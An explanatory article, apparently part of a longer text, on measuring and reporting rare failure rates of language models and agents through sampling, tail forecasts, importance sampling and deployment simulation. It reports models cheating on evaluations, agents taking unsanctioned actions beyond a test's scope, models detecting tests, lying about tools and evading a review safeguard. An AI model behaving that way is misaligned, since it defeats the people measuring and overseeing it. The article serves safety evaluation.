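Some services also keep information about a customer between conversations, so the unit might have to be one customer's use over a month. Failures for different customers are not always independent either, because an error in a policy document can cause failures in every conversation that relies on it until somebody corrects it.

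Agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, depend even more on their earlier steps. If an agent updating a customer database deletes a column by mistake on step 3 of 40, the remaining 37 steps all work on damaged data. Counting 38 failures would greatly overstate the number of separate mistakes, but a test that restored the database before each step would miss the damage.

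The natural unit for an agent is the whole task, including the state it leaves files and accounts in. Zhao points out that an agent may do something unacceptable before giving a correct final answer, so the oracle has to examine the steps as well as the result. The profile must also cover which tools are working, what the agent has permission to do and when a person steps in. Larger units make testing slower. If each task took an hour, the 3,000 failure-free demands needed to support a failure probability of 0.001 would take 3,000 hours of testing.

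## Rare language model failures at the scale of deployment

A company tests a chatbot on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from real use, and every answer is acceptable. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3 in 10,000. If users then send a billion prompts a day, the bound allows up to 300,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the company would have to test 3 billion prompts without a failure.

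*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million probability per message happens about 2,500 times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that failures nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use.

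### Two models with the same average

The earlier contrast between two services with the same failure rate matters even more at this scale. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any prompt, while a second always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. At a billion prompts a day, each fails about 1,000 times a day.

Suppose somebody posts a prompt that has just failed, and 10,000 people try it. The first model has a 99% chance of answering all of them correctly, while the second fails all 10,000 times. Only the second behaves like a program with a classic design fault. To tell the two models apart, an assessor needs the failure probability of individual prompts as well as the average across prompts.

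Real models seem to lie in between. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models that should have refused them. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

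Another language model judged the answers, and even a very good judge makes mistakes over so many. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would seem to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge raised false alarms less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Many requests therefore probably did have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, which a test with one answer per request would usually miss.

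### Extrapolating from the worst prompts in a test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried to predict how a model would behave on many thousands of prompts after testing it on at most 1,000. They call a prompt's failure probability its elicitation probability, the probability that an answer to the prompt shows a particular unwanted behaviour.

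The first step is to measure the elicitation probability of each test prompt. This gives more information than a pass or fail result, because a prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries and one that fails once in a billion would both almost certainly pass a single trial.

They then keep only the ten highest values. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth highest is roughly the level that one prompt in 100 reaches, and the highest is roughly the level that one in 1,000 reaches.

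Next, they convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, they assume that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. On a graph of ln S against ψ, the tail is then a straight line, and they fit it to the ten points.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail of this shape. The theory does not imply that elicitation probabilities belong to the Gumbel type, so Jones and colleagues justify the assumption by analogy with other regularities in language models and by how well the forecasts work.

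To forecast the highest score among n prompts, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

(The published formula has the wrong sign in front of b.) Converting the score back into a probability gives the forecast.

Under this result, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same proportion. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4, and does so again with each further tenfold increase.

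| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 0.065 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.45 |

A test in which no prompt failed more than once in 10,000 tries leads to a forecast that the worst of a billion prompts will fail nearly half the time.

The forecast is sensitive to the highest values in the test. If the highest value among the 1,000 test prompts had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for a billion prompts would have been 0.02 instead of 0.45. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which prompts happen to be in the test.

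They also use the line to forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5, and the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of n prompts once. For a million prompts, that chance is about 63% for both models above. Their highest elicitation probabilities differ, however. The first model's is one in a million, and the second's is 1 if the failing prompt is among the million.

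### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A separate language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic, and Jones and colleagues split them at random into small test sets and larger sets to simulate deployment. They tested two 2024 versions of Claude and their base models.

In most of this work, "failure" meant one particular harmful answer, word for word. Its probability takes little compute to obtain, because the model already calculates a probability for every token. But the same information can be worded in many other ways, so these figures are lower than the probability of a harmful answer of any kind.

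The table shows the typical factor by which the forecasts were wrong, calculated from the average errors on a logarithmic scale. The simpler method in the last column fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Quantity forecast | Straight-line tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
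| Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |

A typical error of a factor of 47 is large, although the quantity being forecast ranges over many orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a typical factor of at least 2,500. Using 1,000 test prompts instead of 100 reduced the typical error for a forecast about 10,000 prompts from a factor of about 140 to a factor of 19.

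The line's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, and a forecast that is too high is the safer error. In a further experiment, the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. Real services may need longer forecasts than those Jones and colleagues tested. They never forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation. On the graph, this doubles the length of the line beyond the data, though they describe it as only slightly more extrapolation.

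A smaller experiment came closer to what an assessor wants to know. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and counted any answer that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. Forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but many of these probabilities were already high, which leaves less room for error. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 in the larger set, the forecast gave warning 75% of the time.

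They also tested for misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power, resist being switched off or move its own data elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model for a particular application, across 100,000 versions. Forecasts of the share of system prompts that led the model to choose the misaligned answer were typically off by a factor of 11. A system prompt applies to everyone who uses the application, so a single bad one could affect thousands of people.

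The straight line is least helpful for a fault like the second model's. Suppose the elicitation probabilities of ordinary prompts follow the line perfectly, but one prompt in a million contains an odd combination of characters that always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt. If it doesn't include one, the ten highest values all come from ordinary prompts and contain no information about the odd ones. The forecast works only if the worst prompts in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst prompts in the test.

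*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the same forecast outside language models. It trains AI agents to try to make their results on a small set of tasks a better predictor of their worst results on a large one.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated sampling because it takes a lot of computation. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) say in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that ordinary sampling needs around 10¹¹ answers to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10%.

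Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed with importance sampling, an established method for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter the model so that it produces harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer to correct for the alteration. The weight of answer x is p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model produces x and q(x) is the probability that the altered one does. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failing answers, divided by the total number of answers sampled.

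Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 times, and the altered model does so one time in five. If every harmful answer has become 2,000 times as likely, each one counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. With 100 harmful answers out of 500, the estimate is

(100 × 1/2,000)/500 = 0.0001,

which is correct. Five hundred answers from the original model would have had a 95% chance of containing no failure at all.

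A strongly altered model fails often, but its answers are ones the original would hardly ever give, so the weights vary erratically from answer to answer. Angell and colleagues therefore search for an alteration that makes harmful answers common but keeps them similar to the original model's. They report that their estimates match those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

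The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt. If the probability of failure is 10⁻⁴, a sample of that size contains one failure on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Some of the published estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², are far too low to check against these samples.

Liu and colleagues re-ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B for three categories of harmful request, using about 1,000 answers each time. The average estimates differed from the reference values by 31%, 44% and 129%. The largest error is only a factor of 2.3, but the failures were not very rare, with probabilities between 0.0025 and 0.04. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, whose errors were between 14% and 26%. They made only five runs, and the reference value for the 129% error was based on about 25 failures, so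 it is uncertain by roughly 40% either way.

They also tested what happens when an assessor changes the definition of a failure after sampling. On a small story-writing model, they widened the definition until failures were more than six times as common, then rescored the stored answers. The importance sampling estimate was 58% too low because the altered model had concentrated on the original kind of failure and rarely produced the newly included ones. A company that revises its safety policy may therefore have to repeat the sampling.

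### Failures that the altered model rarely produces

The same thing can happen even when the definition stays the same. Yang and colleagues explain that an altered model may often produce one kind of failure but rarely produce another that matters just as much.

Suppose the original model can give two kinds of harmful answer to a prompt, each with probability 0.0005, so its true failure probability is 0.001. The altered model gives the first kind half the time but the second kind only once in 100,000 answers. In 500 answers, an assessor sees about 250 of the first kind, each with a weight of 0.001, and almost certainly none of the second, so her estimate is about 0.0005, half the true value.

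If an answer of the second kind turns up, its weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 0.1, a hundred times the true value. The method is correct on average, but 99.5% of the time its estimate is too low. Nothing looks wrong in those runs, because all the weights she sees are equal. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual check of how much the observed weights vary cannot rule out this problem.

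Their own method estimates probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, and they could check the estimates because they chose events whose probabilities could also be calculated another way. In most cases, the event was a particular token appearing in a short text from a small model. This is good evidence that the mathematics works for very rare events, but harmful answers can take far more varied forms than a single token.

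Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights or at least its token probabilities, which companies that rent a model often lack. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* points out that using these methods on agents may also be dangerous if the failures are severe, because the methods work by causing many failures during the test. An assessor estimating how often an agent deletes a database, for example, would need to run the test on a disposable copy.

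### A forecast for unseen prompts

The probability of a harmful answer to one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for another. Angell and colleagues used a separate language model to reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to draw a harmful answer. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 0.19.

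They then used the estimates to forecast the worst prompt in a new set. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 2% of test prompts have a failure probability above 0.1, a new set of 100 prompts has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests, about 2,300 prompts, and their forecasts agreed well with the results on the other 5,400.

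This was an easy test of the forecast. The rewordings were divided at random, so almost every "unseen" prompt was a new wording of a request that was also in the test set. Keeping all 25 versions of a request in the same set would have tested whether the forecast works for new requests. The test was also easy because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set.

Unlike Jones and colleagues, Angell and colleagues did not extend the tail beyond the data. If no test prompt exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and their forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. They suggest using importance sampling to measure each prompt's failure probability and the straight line from Jones and colleagues to extrapolate, but they did not test this combination.

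### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

Both forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. This was true in both papers because the two sets of prompts were random splits of a single collection. The results show how well the forecasts work when the assumption holds, but not how often it holds for a real service.

The k-fold rule for reused software limits the rise in the average failure probability, and a similar rule applies to the worst prompt. If no prompt becomes more than k times as common in deployment, the share of prompts above any given score rises at most k-fold, so n prompts from the new distribution are no worse than kn prompts from the old one. In the invented example, with k equal to 1,000, a million new prompts would be at worst like a billion original prompts, and the forecast for the highest elicitation probability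 would rise from 0.065 to at most 0.45.

So a moderate change in use has the same effect as a longer extrapolation, including the added uncertainty. A new kind of prompt is worse, because k is then infinite and the old test gives no limit. New kinds of prompts can appear when a developer connects the model to a new tool, or when users discover that it can do something they had not tried.

Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or from a small public trial. Neither source would reflect later changes, so they also propose continuing the measurements after release. A company could track the highest elicitation probability in its live traffic and update the forecast as new prompts arrive.

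### Users who search for failures

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that attacks can make rare failures much more common in deployment. An attacker reads each answer and adjusts the next prompt, rather than drawing prompts at random from an operational profile. The simulated attackers in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not adapt in this way.

Suppose two language models have the same average failure rate, but the first fails once in a million tries on every prompt, while the second fails every time on one prompt in a million and never on the others. An attacker would gain nothing by searching for prompts that make the first model fail, since all prompts are equally likely to do so. Against the second, random guessing would also take a million prompts on average, but she would have to succeed only once. After that she could cause a failure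 whenever she liked, or tell other people how. The second model is therefore far more useful to an attacker.

The measured failure rate can depend heavily on which wording of a request is tested. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts to 11% of the requests as originally worded, and to 61% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. The worst rewording represents somebody who tries them all, so the average over rewordings is a better measure for people who ask once in their own words.

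Random testing cannot put a useful limit on the risk that an attacker will make a model fail. If ten thousand random prompts produce no failures, failing prompts are probably rare, but an attacker needs only one. Estimates of this risk therefore need a different measure of exposure, such as the number of attempts an attacker can make or the computing time they can use.

Jones and colleagues simulated a tester with a fixed budget who could generate prompts with either a cheap model or a better, more expensive one. They used their forecasts to predict which model would find the prompt with the higher elicitation probability. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always predicting the more common outcome. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The simulated tester used a fixed way of writing prompts,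 so the results are little evidence about a tester who learns from each attempt.

Companies also use people and programs to search for failures directly. Yang and colleagues point out that finding a prompt that causes a failure does not show how often the failure will occur. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others because it tried the wrong kind of prompt. If a team searches for a month and finds nothing, the company has some evidence about attackers with similar skills and budget, but no failure rate for ordinary users.

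## How failure rates from AI evaluations are reported

AI test results often reach the public as a single number, such as a percentage or a number of hours. To use that number, readers need to know which demands produced it, what the testers counted as a failure and what state the system was in. Several results published in 2026 show how much these details matter.

### One model, three time horizons

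METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model fails half the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled person would take to do it. In June, METR (2026) calculated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways, differing only in how cheating was treated.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
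|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

A model's reported success rate can depend heavily on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six properly, cheats on eight and fails the other six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (six out of 12) if the testers leave out the eight tasks where it cheated.

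An employer who needs properly finished work would want the 30% figure. The 70% is the model's chance of getting a passing score by any means. The 50% covers only the tasks where the model did not cheat, which may be the easier ones, so it is not a compromise between the other two. Excluding the attempts where GPT-5.6 Sol cheated also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

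METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) reports that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so 270 hours is far outside the range of the test. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Another tester could therefore get a different time horizon from the same model and tasks.

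### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security test in July. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. A standard 95% interval contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share:

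|10/122 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/122).

Solving for p gives an interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. This interval covers only chance variation between repeated runs of the same test with the same mix of models. The seven models tested differed a great deal.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
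| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| **All** | **122** | **10** | **8.2%** | **4.5% to 14.4%** |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run, the overall figure would probably have been nearer 21%.

The intervals are also too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and other materials online with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them, so the first affected run made others more likely. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent, so a repeat of the whole test might produce no affected runs, or many more than ten.

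The test conditions were very different from ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it seem impossible without going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people.

The k-fold rule for reused software cannot convert the 8.2% into a rate for ordinary use. The rule allows only for a change in how often each demand occurs, and a model with its filters on is also a different system from the one tested. Most of the differences should make such behaviour rarer in ordinary use, but the test does not measure how much rarer. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

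### Models that can tell they are being tested

A reactor protection system responds to a simulated emergency exactly as it would to a real one with the same signals, but a language model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test in the prompt. Whether a demand looks like a test can therefore affect the outcome, so testers who use only obvious tests are sampling from the wrong demand profile.

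Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of prompts that it takes for tests and 2% of all others. It recognises 99% of test prompts, and mistakes 5% of real prompts for tests. Its failure rates are

- in testing: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% = 0.12%
- in use: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% = 1.9%.

The model fails 16 times as often in use as in testing. With a million test prompts, the 95% interval would narrow to about 0.11% to 0.13%, but it would still not include the failure rate in use.

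The two recognition rates are close to real measurements. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved in real ChatGPT conversations, in simulated ones and in ordinary tests. Some of the tests looked for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it, or for reward hacking, in which it gets a good score without doing the task as intended.

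| Source | Identified as a test | Model's reasoning mentions being tested | Model reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The first column shows how often a separate copy of GPT-5.2 called a finished conversation a test when the researchers asked it to judge. These results show that the conversations contained clues that they were tests, mostly in their format, but not that the model noticed those clues while working. The other two columns come from monitors that read the model's written reasoning, so they miss anything the model did not write down.

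The 26.8% also depends on the mix of tests. One scheming test supplied about 60% of the samples, and the model mentioned being tested in 44% of those. The share was no higher than 14% in any other scheming test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, another testing organisation, found awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The two figures don't show whether Astra is more aware than GPT-5.2, because the models may have taken different tests.

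None of these figures measures how much awareness of being tested changes the failure rate. OpenAI says such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. To measure the effect, testers would have to give a model the same task with and without signs of a test. Awareness may sometimes make behaviour worse, since an agent that thinks nobody real is involved may do things it would otherwise avoid. AISI is unsure how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

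### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by testing new models on real conversations. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast for the new model. After release, they applied the same checks to the new model's real conversations.

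The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

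OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 over several releases. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21.

The researchers registered their forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4. They revised the forecasts afterwards, having improved the simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

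Over all 20 categories, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior about as well as assuming that they would be the same as the previous model's. The simulation was better for categories that changed a lot, and came closer in eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

GPT-5 Thinking flagged misbehaviour for both the forecast and the result, so their agreement does not show that either is the true rate. If it wrongly flagged one good reply in 10,000, it would add about 10 per 100,000 to both figures. Those errors would account for most of the 11.4 per 100,000 it flagged for help with non-violent wrongdoing, and the forecast would still look accurate.

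Williams and colleagues found that the biggest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the results should have matched the observed rates but often did not. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The rates apply only to the kinds of conversation in the sample. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats. If people choose Temporary Chats for sensitive questions, the sample may contain too few sensitive questions. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000.

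Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its predictions for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour involving agents and tools than for the rest, probably because the old conversations contain little such work.

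### What system cards and test reports state

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model that describes how they tested it and what they found. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 includes Challenging Prompts, a test of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the test's results with the rates of misbehavior in actual use.

| Category | Unsafe answers in the test, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Flagged per 100,000 replies in use, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 |
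|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 11.4 → 13.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

For graphic violence, GPT-5.4's failure rate in the test is about 1,200 times its rate in use, which is to be expected because the test is made up of difficult prompts. More surprisingly, a rate can rise in the test while falling in use, as happened with unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing. Over three releases, 13 of the rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The test predicted the direction of change correctly for seven of them, and the simulation did so for 12.

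OpenAI has since applied simulation to coding agents. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees and found more misbehaviour than with GPT-5.4 in most categories. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes a simulation of more than 54,000 such tasks. The tasks are real, but OpenAI's staff may use a coding agent quite differently from its customers.

According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in that simulation. Converting this ratio to a rate requires the flag count for one of the models. Astra never tried to get round a safeguard called Auto-Review, while Sol's rate was 5%. The upper bound on Astra's rate depends on how many tasks gave it an opportunity to try. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.006% if all 54,000 tasks did, but 3% if only 100 did.

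The next table compares the details that accompany three of the results above.

| | METR's post | AISI's incident report | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Seven models, two of them named | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Demands | Software tasks | One cyber challenge on two simulated networks | Filtered ChatGPT conversations |
| Exposure | Over 100 tasks, according to Transformer | 122 runs | About 700,000 conversations after release |
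| Failure | Task unfinished, or finished by cheating | Action outside the scope of the test | Any of 20 listed misbehaviours |
| Judge | Task scoring and checks for cheating | Automated scans and experts | GPT-5 Thinking |
| Safeguards | Unclear | Cyber filters off | Meant to match ChatGPT |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for two of three figures | None | One standard error, on charts |

METR had access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, but does not specify in its post which one produced the time horizons. METR discloses that OpenAI had to review and approve the post, and says it did not change its conclusions as a result. The error bars in the last column extend one standard error either way, so they cover the true rate only about two-thirds of the time.

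### Reporting zero failures

A result of "0.0%" is hard to interpret without the number of trials. In the Challenging Prompts test, the result for extremism was 0.0% for four successive models, while the rate in use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

A tester who finds no failures should report the number of trials and the upper bound on the failure rate from the 3/n rule. For 100,000 independent conversations, that bound is 0.003%.

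Some researchers replace an observed failure rate of zero with a small positive estimate so they can calculate ratios. Williams and colleagues add half a failure and one trial, so zero failures in 2,000 trials becomes 0.5/2,001, or 0.025%. The upper bound for the same result is 0.15%, six times higher than this estimate.

A report that a search found no new kind of misbehaviour should include how common a kind would have to be for the search to find it. Williams and colleagues found no new kind in about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's conversations. They assumed that their search would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out new kinds with a rate above about 0.003%. The 3/n rule would have given a limit of 0.0004%, but it assumes that the search never misses a case.

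### When a figure expires

Strictly, a failure rate applies to only one version of a system, as with Waymo's software releases. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, the rate of lying about tools tripled, and more than half of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Zhao counts a service's model, instructions, documents and filters as part of its version, along with how the software picks tokens and how requests are routed between models. Changing the token selection or the routing can also change the failure rate.

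A change in the grader or scoring rules can also change the measured failure rate, even if the service stays the same. OpenAI changed its graders after publishing the GPT-5 system card, so Williams and colleagues had to recalculate GPT-5's results before comparing them with those of later models. Zhao therefore recommends recording the versions of the grader and the scoring rules separately from the version of the service.

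The way people use a model also changes over time. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in service than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within a model's time in service. A report should therefore give the dates of its sample, and a company can check a few conversations regularly between full tests.

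### A usable report of one rate

Suppose the company in Zhao's invented example tests its billing service again and announces that "the assistant fails 1.8% of the time". A customer can't conclude from this that one answer in 55 will be wrong, nor can a buyer at another company assume the same rate for its own customers. A fuller report might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 36 serious failures in 2,000 conversations, or 1.8%; 95% upper bound 2.4% |
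| Service | Version 4.2, including its model, instructions, billing documents and filters |
| Use | Random sample of disputed-bill conversations in English, 1 to 31 August 2026 |
| Unit | One whole conversation, with no more than one per customer |
| Failure | Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private details, or a false claim that the dispute is settled |
| Not a failure | Passing the customer to a member of staff |
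| Judge | Two trained reviewers, who caught 98 of 100 known failures |
| Conditions | Live service with all filters on, so no signs of a test |
| Breakdown | Late fees: 16 failures in 1,600. Duplicate charges: 20 failures in 400 |
| Zero result | No disclosures of private details; 95% upper bound 0.15% |
| Not covered | Other languages, deliberate attacks |
| Valid until | 31 December 2026, or any change to the service or its users |

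The buyer can use this report to estimate the failure rate for her own customers. The service failed in 1% of conversations about late fees and 5% of those about duplicate charges. If her customers' disputes are split evenly between the two, she should expect about 3% of conversations to fail. This assumes that she uses the same version with similar documents and that her customers' disputes resemble those in the sample.
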